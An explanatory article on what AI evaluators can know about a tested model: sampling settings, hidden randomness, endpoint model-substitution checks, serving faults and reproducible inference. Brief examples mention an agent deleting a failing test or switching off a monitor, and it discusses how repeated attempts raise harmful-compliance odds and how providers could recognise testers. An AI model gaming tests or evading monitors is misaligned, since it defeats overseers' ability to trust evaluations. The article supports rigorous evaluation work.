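# What evaluators can know about a model under test: sandbox conditions, sampling settings and hidden randomness

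## The parts of a model test and where chance enters

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI system an input and scores the output by a rule. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and they cite outside evaluators' results when they tell governments and the public that the model is safe enough to deploy. The systems tested are mostly large language models, which read and write text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Many now work as agents, issuing commands to a computer and reading the results, sometimes for hundreds of steps, until the task ends.

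Evaluations produce behavioural findings, which are claims about how often a model does something, such as "it solves 60% of these tasks" or "it never tried to switch off the monitor". These findings depend on other parts of the test as well as the model, and the same model can pass a test on one attempt and fail it on the next. How much an evaluator can learn about the model therefore depends on how much they know about the rest of the test.

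### A coding task and its parts

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example of a test in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. An agent must repair a login system that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. Two test files check that the repaired system rejects an empty password and a missing one. Code-analysis tools look for errors and security holes, a second language model scores the quality of the code against a written rubric, and another check searches the security log for a blocked login. The last check confirms that the agent read the authentication code, edited a file and ran the tests. Anthropic included this many checks for illustration, and says that coding evaluations usually rely on just unit tests and a rubric.

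Suppose the agent works in a container, a closed-off bundle of files and programs on the evaluator's machine. Besides the wording of the task, these parts decide the result:

- the weights, the numbers that training fixed and that make this model differ from another;
- the serving software and the hardware under it, which compute the model's output from the weights;
- the sampling settings, which govern how the server picks each token;
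- the system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the task;
- the harness, the software that gives the model its prompts, tools and memory, runs the tasks and records the steps;
- the sandbox, here the container, with its files, installed programs and whatever network connection it has;
- the grader, meaning all the checks together.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, divides a similar list by who controls each part. The evaluator chooses the prompts, harness, sandbox and scoring. The evaluator reaches the model through an endpoint, the network address where a provider serves it, and the provider chooses the software, the hardware and the limits on output length. The evaluator also chooses the sampling settings, but only from those the provider supports.

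### The result as a function

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write an agent's run (one attempt at one task) as an alternation between model and environment. At step k the model receives a context Cₖ, which holds everything so far, and produces an output Aₖ. The sandbox answers with a response Rₖ, such as the printout of a test. Both join the context for the next step:

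Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ ⊕ Aₖ ⊕ Rₖ

where ⊕ means "followed by". (A harness that shortens or summarises long contexts would need a further term.) The whole chain, from first prompt to last response, is the transcript. The grader scores the transcript, the final state of the sandbox, or both. The difference matters, because an agent can write that it has fixed the login while the bug is still there.

Chance can enter at either link. The output Aₖ depends on the context, the weights, the serving software and the settings, and also on random numbers that the server draws. The response Rₖ depends on the command and the state of the sandbox, and on accidents such as a slow network. One line holds all of this:

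y = F(c, ω)

Here y is the result, and c is the test conditions, meaning everything besides the task that can change the result and could in principle be written down: the served model, settings, prompt, tools, sandbox, grader and time of the run. ω is whatever still differs between two runs with the same c. The evaluator may be able to set or record some of ω, for instance by fixing the random numbers. The rest is hidden randomness, variation whose source the evaluator can neither set nor record.

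The line between c and ω depends on what the evaluator knows as well as on the machine. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dating the Model* that some providers insert the current date into a system prompt that users do not see. A score that shifts from one day to the next looks like noise to a tester until they learn about the inserted date and can record it as another condition.

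### Sampling the next token

The random numbers in ω come mostly from the way a language model writes. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, the logit z. The server turns the logits into probabilities with a setting called the temperature, T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

In a simplified example, the vocabulary has only three tokens. The agent has just read the login code, and its next token determines whether it will edit a file, run the tests or search for more code. The logits for these tokens are 2, 1 and 0.

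| Token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| edit | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 | 1 |
| test | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 | 0 |
| search | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0 |

At temperature 1 the three exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. They add up to 11.107, and dividing each by that sum gives the probabilities in the column. At 0.5 the logits double before exponentiation, so the exponentials are 54.598, 7.389 and 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds between any two tokens, so "edit" goes from 2.7 times as likely as "test" to 7.4 times. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so servers use the limiting case, called greedy decoding, and always choose the most probable token.

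To choose, the server lays the probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, draws a number u in that range, and picks the option whose stretch contains u. Suppose u is 0.80. At temperature 1, "edit" covers the stretch up to 0.665 and "test" covers 0.665 to 0.910, so the agent runs the tests. At temperature 0.5, "edit" reaches up to 0.867, so the same draw leads the agent to edit the file. A pseudorandom generator produces the draws, and its starting number, the seed, determines all of them. Anyone who knows the probabilities and the seed can work out every choice.

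A single draw seldom matters much, but a run contains thousands. If the most probable token had a probability of 0.99 at each of 1,000 positions, only about one sampled run in 23,000 would choose it every time. Most departures from the most probable token are harmless, such as a different variable name. Others lead the agent to take a different approach, and because each output joins the context, the departure affects everything that follows.

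### Sources of variation

Deliberate sampling is the variation that providers intend and evaluators can control most. Nearly any evaluator can request a temperature, but Epoch AI notes that not all providers offer a seed. Without a seed, the evaluator cannot fix the random draws, though the transcript still records the resulting tokens.

Numerical differences arise in the server. Computers round their arithmetic, and the rounding can change with the hardware, the software version and the batch (the group of requests that the server computes together), so outputs may differ even at temperature 0. An evaluator who runs a model with published weights on their own machines can control all three factors, but a customer of a commercial endpoint cannot control them or log them properly. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes serving software that returns bit-for-bit identical outputs, though with drawbacks.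 For commercial endpoints, the closest thing to a log is the system fingerprint, a field that OpenAI returns with its answers. It helps users track changes in the server's configuration but does not record the batch.

The environment changes too. A test suite may time out on a busy machine, or a package the agent downloads may have a new version. The evaluator can set nearly everything inside a sealed container, including the clock, but if the task needs the live web, the evaluator can only log what came back. Graders can add chance because the second language model that scores the login code against a rubric also samples tokens on a server.

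Undisclosed changes to the service are the hardest to deal with. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, lists silent model updates and replaced low-level server code among the reasons identical requests get different answers. A customer cannot prevent such a change, or log one that nobody announced. The paper's partial remedy was to use a fixed model version where the provider offered one and to run any two methods under comparison on the same day. *Revisiting Quantum Code Generation* (2026) warns that even explicit version names do not ensure long-term reproducibility, because providers update and retire models, and calls its results "time-indexed performance snapshots".

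For an outside tester, hidden randomness consists mainly of numerical differences and undisclosed changes. Rounding differences mostly scatter results around a stable rate, so more runs average them out. More runs don't correct for an undisclosed update, because it changes the rate itself. An evaluator who does a thousand runs the day after such an update will get a precise figure but attribute it to the wrong version of the model.

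### What "fully characterised" can mean

Characterising a model means stating how often it shows each behaviour of interest under specified conditions. People who ask whether a model has been *fully* characterised may have any of three aims in mind, and some of these are much harder to achieve than others.

To predict the outcome of a single run exactly, an evaluator needs to know both c and ω, including every random draw and rounding error. An example of such a prediction is that this agent, on this attempt, will edit the file and pass.

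A more modest aim is the rate of a behaviour under fixed conditions. Let b be 1 if the behaviour occurs in a run (say, the agent deletes a failing test when it should be repairing the login) and 0 if it does not. The rate is

p(c) = Pr(b = 1 | c)

where the probability runs over ω. Nobody needs to know ω to estimate this, just as nobody needs the physics of a toss to find out whether a coin is biased. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) takes a related view of business software: the executions need not be identical, and what counts is whether they differ in properties relevant to the process. The login repair can be correct in a hundred different wordings. Exact repetition is in fact poor evidence about a rate, since a thousand replays with one seed and everything else held still are a thousand copies of one draw.

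The rate exists only if ω behaves in a stable way. On a shared endpoint, ω depends partly on other customers' traffic, so an estimate strictly applies only to the period when the evaluator made it.

The most ambitious aim is to know p(c) for every c, that is, across all prompts, tools, sandboxes, settings and dates. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different prompts of just ten tokens. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that sampling alone cannot cover the input space efficiently, and there are arguments that no finite amount of testing could. Yet ordinary safety claims often take this form. For example, "The model does not sabotage code" has no conditions attached, although the evidence for it always comes from particular conditions.

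### What each evaluator can see

The same test looks different to the company that built the model, to an outside tester with access before release, and to a member of the public with an account.

| Part of the test | Developer | Outside tester before release | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Has them and can name the exact version | Queries a version that the developer supplies | Sees a version name |
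| Serving software, batch | Can set and log | Sees what the developer shares | Sees neither |
| Sampling settings | Sets all | Sets some, or all by agreement | Sets those the endpoint offers |
| Token probabilities | Sees all | Sees them by agreement | Sees some, on some endpoints |
| Raw reasoning | Sees it | Sees it by agreement | Depends on the endpoint |
| System prompt | Sees all | Sees it if the developer discloses it | Sees only their own part |
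| Harness, sandbox, grader | Own choice | Own choice | Own choice |

The access that testers get by agreement varies widely. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) had already divided access into levels, and Charnock and colleagues describe them in more detail. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, sometimes including the model's raw reasoning. Grey-box access adds a choice of sampling algorithm and a view of log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities. In the example above, a grey-box tester would see the odds of 0.665 to 0.245 from one request, while a black-box tester would have to repeat the request many times to estimate them. White-box access extends to the model's internal computations. Information about the deployment is separate from these levels, and a developer may disclose the system prompt but not the sampling settings.

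Time also limits testing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while the outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. During a longer test, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version tested may differ from the one released to the public.

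Access for a few testers widened during 2026. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reported that third parties were often limited to a black-box endpoint, at the developer's discretion. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that this access excludes model architecture. In November, OpenAI reached an agreement with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what they may receive, including model checkpoints (saved versions from training), source code and monitoring systems.

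Access of this kind could let outsiders log an unannounced update or a change of serving software, depending on the terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI may withhold information from one assessor, Apollo Research, on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and that another, Transluce, sees only models and documents that OpenAI has approved beforehand.

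A member of the public has the least information but has the advantage of testing the model people use, through the same endpoint. The provider's safety filters can hide what that model is able to do, and rate limits may keep the tester from making enough runs for a statistically significant result.

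## Finding out which model and settings an endpoint serves

An evaluator who tests a model through a commercial endpoint names the model in each request, and the provider commits to answering with that model. Many names include a date, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06, to indicate that the version will not change. The provider's documentation lists the settings customers can choose and their defaults. Some responses also include a fingerprint of the serving configuration. The provider supplies all of this information, and the evaluator usually cannot inspect the server to confirm it.

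An endpoint can serve a different model from the one requested. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI began answering requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with a larger model, Ministral-3-14B. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detected the change by sampling the endpoint's answers every day, and Together AI explained it in its changelog.

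### Settings that testers can choose and read

Besides temperature and the seed, many endpoints have a top-p setting. The server ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p, and draws only from that group. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, the tester may also be able to set the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model writes. Some endpoints also return log-probabilities.

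*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 providers as of March 2025. Seven gave customers full control of the usual sampling settings, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek gave partial control. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for the 20 most probable tokens at each position, but Anthropic, Mistral, Amazon Bedrock and Nebius returned none.

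Lists like this go out of date within months. By that summer Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, were collecting log-probabilities from Nebius every hour. Of the 710 endpoints that answered them on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. They also observed that between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models.

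In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They turned reasoning off where they could and requested the lowest available effort for the other models, so the models may also have differed in how much they reasoned before answering.

An evaluator has to check the documentation on the day of the test and then confirm that the endpoint behaves as documented, because the provider may have implemented a setting wrongly. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) report that many endpoints behave differently at temperature 0 from what their behaviour just above 0 would suggest, and suspect that the code handles 0 as a special case.

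### Faults that the provider has not noticed

The provider can also be mistaken about what its endpoint serves. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers degraded the answers of several Claude models. Anthropic explained them in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

On 5 August, a routing fault began sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version with a much longer context. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased this share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The routing was also "sticky", so once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its follow-up requests tended to go there too.

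On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers, and they occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very rare. Some users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some generated code had obvious syntax errors. The error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The remaining fault lay in the software that picks tokens. The servers computed probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some of the steps to 32 bits. Two steps could then disagree about which token was most probable, and that token sometimes dropped out altogether. Anthropic had patched this for temperature 0 in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the patch, believing that the rewrite had fixed the cause. Removing the patch exposed a deeper bug that made a shortcut for finding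 the most probable tokens return wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the problems users were complaining about. Anthropic says this was because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and because the evaluations were noisy. For example, suppose a model normally solves 60% of a set of tasks, but only 40% when it runs on a misconfigured server. If 16% of the runs go to that server, the score falls to 56.8%. On 200 tasks the standard error is about 3.5 points, so this 3.2-point drop would look like chance variation.

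Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident log on its status page, announced on 12 September that the company had found the root causes. The full explanation followed on 17 September, six weeks after the routing fault began. Anyone who evaluated Sonnet 4 during those six weeks had the correct model name and honest documentation, but may not have tested the model's intended behaviour. Test conditions under the same model name also differed depending on where the tester bought access. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud.

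### Comparing samples of text

A collection of outputs can reveal that a model has changed even when each output looks normal. Later work builds on the approach in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which compares the endpoint's outputs with those of a trusted reference. For a model with published weights, the reference can be a copy on the evaluator's own machine. For a closed model, it can be answers saved earlier from the same endpoint, in which case the test shows whether the endpoint has changed since then.

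1. The evaluator sends the same fixed prompts to the reference and to the endpoint, several times each, with the same settings.
2. They choose a distance between the two samples. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two completions of the same prompt have the same token, and call for a comparison of averages: D = A(reference, reference) + A(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 × A(reference, endpoint), where A is the average agreement between two completions. If both samples come from the same distribution, D should be close to zero.
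3. They pool the completions, shuffle them, deal them into two new groups, and compute D again. The share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the observed one is the permutation p-value.

Suppose a prompt asks for "heads" or "tails", so each completion is one token and two completions either agree (1) or don't (0). In ten completions each, the reference answers heads nine times and the endpoint three times. Within the reference sample, 36 of the 45 pairs agree (0.800). Within the endpoint's sample, 24 of 45 agree (0.533), and across the two samples, 34 of 100 agree (0.340). D is therefore 0.800 + 0.533 − 2 × 0.340 = 0.653.

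There are 184,756 ways to deal the twenty answers into two groups of ten, and 3,652 of them give a D at least this large, so the p-value is 0.020. An evaluator who accepts false alarms 5% of the time would conclude that the distributions differ. With longer text there are too many arrangements to count, so evaluators use a random sample of them, often a thousand.

Gao and colleagues tried this by having five models continue 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. They then quantised some copies of the models, storing the weights in fewer bits so that the models cost less to run, and gave others a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the median power (the share of real changes that the test detected) was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at telling a 16-bit copy from the 32-bit original.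 Its power was 100% when the model was swapped for one from another family and around 75% for swaps within the Llama family.

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports an audit, from the summer of 2024, of 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models. The audit flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of the published weights, and 11 endpoints did. Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine providers disclosed any optimisation that would alter the outputs. One was Together AI, which passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that the company saw nothing before publication.

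The method would also suit an outside tester with pre-release access to a model. They could save a few hundred answers to fixed prompts during the evaluation and later compare them with the public endpoint's answers. If the answers differed, readers would have reason to check whether the pre-release findings still applied. The difference would not prove that the developer had changed the weights, because a new system prompt or safety filter could also cause it.

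A variant for models with published weights, the rank-based uniformity test, needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. *DiFR* (2025) describes a procedure in which the auditor draws typically 100 answers from a local copy of the model and ranks the endpoint's answer among them by its probability under that copy. If the endpoint serves the same model, the ranks should spread evenly from top to bottom. The auditor's own machine does most of the computing and has to be large enough to run the model.

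### Cheaper checks from 2025 and 2026

Model Equality Testing is cheap for a single audit but expensive to repeat every hour. Later methods use shorter outputs. The table compares what each method requires once the evaluator has a reference.

| Method | Endpoint must return | Queries | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing (2024) | Text | 200 to 250 completions per audit | Under $1 per audit |
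| Log-probability tracking (2025) | Log-probabilities of one token | 1 an hour | $0.14 a year |
| Border inputs (2026) | One token of text | 15 an hour | $2.20 a year |
| Distributional fingerprints (2026) | A short answer | 250 per audit | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit |

For log-probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log-probabilities returned with it. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average each token's log-probability over a group of requests. They then take the mean difference between two groups and compute a permutation p-value as above. The method works because nearly any change to a model shifts its probabilities a little everywhere, even on a meaningless prompt.

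They tested it on 290 altered copies of five small models, some with only one step of extra training. They measured the chance that an altered copy gets a larger distance than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915 and Model Equality Testing 0.670. A multiple-choice algebra test did surprisingly well at 0.878, but it would cost $332 a year to run hourly. All three methods did poorly at detecting LoRA, which changes the weights much less than ordinary fine-tuning.

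The researchers then watched 189 live endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. The threshold was strict, at 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual variation, so the count probably leaves out many small changes. The researchers could not verify the suspected changes. They wrote to some of the providers, but Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. They found no suspected changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is some evidence that its dated versions stayed fixed.

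Border inputs make a similar check possible on endpoints that return only text. At temperature 0, a model nearly always gives the same first token, but on a border input two tokens are so close to tied that rounding decides between them. Even a slight change to the weights breaks the near-tie, and the endpoint then returns only one of the two tokens. Chauvin and colleagues find border inputs by sending short random prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They found at least one on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they counted endpoints that needed extra reasoning tokens.

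One such prompt is an unreliable check, because if both tokens are equally likely, three samples from an unchanged model will all be the same token a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore average over five prompts. On altered models, this method scored 0.9 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, while the closest competitor that reads only text scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, the researchers found eight lasting changes, including Together AI's switch to Ministral. The method failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the model's first token was not visible.

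Miao and colleagues test whether a relay (a company that resells access to other companies' models) has secretly substituted a cheaper model. They ask the model to pick an item from a short list, such as a letter, number or colour, because models consistently pick some items more often than others. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted endpoint. The auditor then combines the p-values from the five questions, using a formula that gives the most weight to the smallest ones.

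Across 240 pairings of a claimed and an actual model, the profiles of different models were clearly distinct, even within the Claude, DeepSeek and MiMo families. For the four models in the cost analysis, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct at 250 requests. That average covers 15 substitutes but only one honest relay, so the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 8%. Changing the system prompt or sampling settings sometimes made the test reject the right model too. An auditor who gets a rejection therefore knows that something differs from the reference, but needs other evidence to find out what.

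### Working out a hidden temperature

Sometimes the model is known and the temperature is not, because the provider fixes it or because the tester doubts that the endpoint obeys the request. The softmax formula allows an estimate. For two tokens with logits z₁ and z₂, the logarithm of the odds between them is

ln(p₁ / p₂) = (z₁ − z₂) / T

so dividing the log-odds at temperature 1 by the log-odds in the observed answers gives T.

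Suppose the endpoint reports log-probabilities that correspond to 0.8 for one token and 0.2 for another. The log-odds at temperature 1 are ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386. The tester repeats the request many times and gets the first token in 94% of the answers, so the observed log-odds are ln(0.94 / 0.06) = 2.75. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an estimated temperature of 1.386 / 2.75, or about 0.50.

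Sampling error depends on the number of answers n. The standard error of the observed log-odds is roughly 1 / √(n × 0.94 × 0.06), which leads to these 95% ranges:

| Answers | Range for the temperature |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.39 to 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 to 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.49 to 0.52 |

A hundred answers are thus enough to rule out a temperature of 1, but not to distinguish 0.5 from 0.7.

The calculation assumes that the endpoint reports log-probabilities from before it applies the temperature, as in Chauvin and colleagues' definition. If it reported them from afterwards, they would already correspond to probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06, and the estimated temperature would be 1 whatever the real value was. A tester can check by requesting two temperatures, if the endpoint accepts them, and seeing whether the reported log-probabilities change.

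It also assumes that truncation has not removed either token. With a top-p of 0.75, the first token would reach the threshold by itself, so the second would never appear and the tester would wrongly infer a temperature of 0. Truncation that removes only other tokens doesn't change the odds between these two, so it doesn't affect the estimate.

The reported probabilities also contain some error. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much rounding makes token probabilities vary between identical runs. They found the largest variation for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, a range that includes both tokens in the example. If the reported 0.80 should have been 0.78, the estimate would drop from 0.50 to 0.46. Averaging the log-probabilities over repeated requests or using several prompts reduces this error.

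### How sampling settings affect refusals

A hidden temperature can distort refusal rates, which are a common safety finding. If the first token decides whether a model refuses a harmful request, and the model complies 20% of the time at temperature 1, it will comply 5.9% of the time at 0.5 and never at 0. Three evaluators who used these settings would therefore report different compliance rates for the same weights.

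The gap matters more if an attacker can try repeatedly. In ten attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 89% at temperature 1 and 45% at temperature 0.5. A test at temperature 0 would suggest that the chance is zero.

Lowering the temperature favors whichever option is already more probable, so it can make a model look either safer or less safe. If a model complies with a prompt with probability 0.6 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that probability to 0.69. The overall refusal rate can therefore rise or fall, depending on the mix of prompts. Real refusals also depend on more than one token, because a model may start to comply and then stop, so evaluators need to measure the effect on the model they are testing.

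The seed, by contrast, doesn't change the underlying refusal rate, but it does change which prompts a model refuses on a given pass. If an evaluator sends 100 prompts once each and the model has a 20% chance of complying with each one, a single pass will usually give between 16 and 24 harmful answers. Another seed may give a different count, so an evaluator who compares two models on one seed each could easily mistake chance variation for a real difference.

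A top-p setting can hide rare behaviour. Anthropic says in its postmortem that it typically uses a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999. At 0.99, a harmful continuation that can only begin with a token in the least probable 1% will never occur, however many runs an evaluator does. That is reassuring about the product as served, but the same weights could still produce the continuation with top-p switched off.

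Cai and colleagues measured how temperature affects benchmark accuracy and found that, for most benchmarks, scores varied little between repeated runs at temperatures up to 1. They also point out that a provider who keeps the temperature secret can blame a poor score on a high temperature when it has actually substituted a weaker model. The provider could give the same excuse for a surprising refusal rate, although temperature may affect refusals differently from accuracy.

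### What the tests miss

Small changes can escape detection, especially when the auditor sees only text. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the outputs of quantised models from those of the originals, and the classifiers did no better than chance. Model Equality Testing had less than 20% power to detect quantisation in the smaller models they studied, well below the median power that Gao and colleagues had reported across a wider range of changes. With larger models, they mixed answers from the quantised versions with answers from the originals. When the quantised share fell to 20%, the test flagged the endpoint no more often than it would have flagged one serving only the original model.

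Asking the model what it is does not help much. In the same study, models often named their family or developer, but gave reliable details about size or quantisation less than 5% of the time. Models other than Llama usually identified themselves as Llama when the system prompt said they were.

If the provider adds the same hidden system prompt to the trusted endpoint and the one under test, the two samples will match, and the evaluator will attribute the prompt's effects to the model. A prompt may also apply to only one product. On three occasions in 2025, Grok answered users on the social network X under altered system prompts. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the other. Someone who tested Grok through a separate developer endpoint would probably not have seen the effects of those prompts.

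A provider could also deceive testers by treating them differently from other customers. It could recognise well-known benchmark questions, or a stream of requests containing only the letter "x", and send those to the genuine model while other customers get a cheaper one. The tester can make this harder by drawing the check prompts from the evaluation. If the provider then uses the genuine model for all of these prompts, the evaluation results at least describe that model, although they are little evidence of what ordinary customers receive. Disguising the prompts doesn't help if the provider recognises the tester's account, so the tester would also need to buy access through an ordinary one.

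I know of no reason to think most providers do this, and the documented cases above mostly involve faults, cost savings and poor communication.

Chauvin and colleagues add that being caught faking answers would damage a provider's reputation more than failing to announce an update.

Hardware provides stronger evidence than outputs do. Some recent processors can run a model inside a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, and produce a signed statement of which code and weights they loaded. Cai and colleagues found that running an 8-billion-parameter model this way reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with one. The provider has to agree to offer this, and the tester has to trust the hardware manufacturer. For a closed model, the tester also depends on the developer to say which weights the signed statement should match.

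## Making a run repeatable

Rounding errors can make a model answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0, both on commercial endpoints and on an evaluator's own machines. The errors are tiny, but they can change which token is most probable.

### Rounding and the order of a sum

Computers store a model's numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation that keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. As a result, the order of an addition can change its result. Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), gives this example, where 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

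(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer has to store 0.1 + 1e20. That takes more than twenty digits, but the format keeps about sixteen, so the 0.1 is lost. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first and the 0.1 remains.

Language models usually run in a much coarser format, BF16, which uses 16 bits per number, only seven of them for the binary digits after the leading 1. The next number above 1 that BF16 can hold is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is more than half the gap above 1, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 and 0.0016 are added first, the result rounds down to 1, and it rounds down to 1 again after 0.0027 is added. The 32-bit format, FP32, gives the same total in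 both orders.

### From batch size to a different answer

Almost every step of a model's computation contains long sums. The server runs them on a graphics processor (GPU) with many cores, using small programs called kernels. When the batch is large, there are enough sums for each core to add a whole one from start to finish. When the batch is small, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the kernel splits each sum into parts, gives the parts to different cores and adds the partial results. This changes the order of the additions, which slightly changes the logits.

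At most positions this has no effect on the text, because one token is much more probable than the others. Yuan and colleagues report a near-tie where it did. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, with the same question and the same text up to that point, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word in each run, and because that word became part of the context for later tokens, the two answers diverged.

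Fu and colleagues measured these shifts in 50 runs for each combination of model, GPU and batch size they tried. The logits varied by about the same amount whatever the token's probability, but softmax turns equal shifts in logits into unequal shifts in probability. With two tokens, a small change δ in the gap between their logits moves the probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by 0.025 and a probability of 0.99 by only 0.001. Four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, showed similar variation. Fu and colleagues conclude that some models' answers vary more than others' because near-ties between tokens occur more often in those answers or the answers are longer.

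Longer answers are less likely to repeat exactly. If rounding changes one token in a thousand, a 100-token answer will differ between runs about 10% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost always will.

### Eighty answers to one request

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model with published weights. It set the temperature to 0 and let the model write 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

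The company then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add the numbers in each sum in the same order however many requests the server is handling. For instance, when the model attends to 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might split them among four cores, 250 each, and split them differently under a different load. The replacement always splits them into parts of 256, with the remainder in the last part. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

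The new kernels were considerably slower. A server running a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers with the ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with the first version of the new ones. An improved attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than with the ordinary kernels. Thinking Machines Lab had not put much effort into optimising the code.

The experiment also contradicted the popular explanation that parallel threads cause the variation. In this explanation, the cores finish in an unpredictable order and each adds its number to the total when it finishes, so the order of the sum changes by chance. Thinking Machines Lab quotes a passage that makes this argument, which also appears in Yuan and colleagues' paper. But when the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results matched to the last bit. Some kernels do add numbers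 in order of arrival, using "atomic adds", but the computation that turns a prompt into logits rarely needs them. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same answers. A customer sees variation because other customers' requests change the size of the batch.

Later tests mostly support this. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran models from five families on two widely used open-source programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. Repeated runs matched bit for bit as long as the GPU model, software versions, number format, division of the model among GPUs and batch size stayed the same. The exception was a kernel for some models with weights stored as integers, which used atomic adds and gave different results each time. The thread explanation is therefore right for a few kernels, and an evaluator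 who runs a quantised model should check which kernel the software uses.

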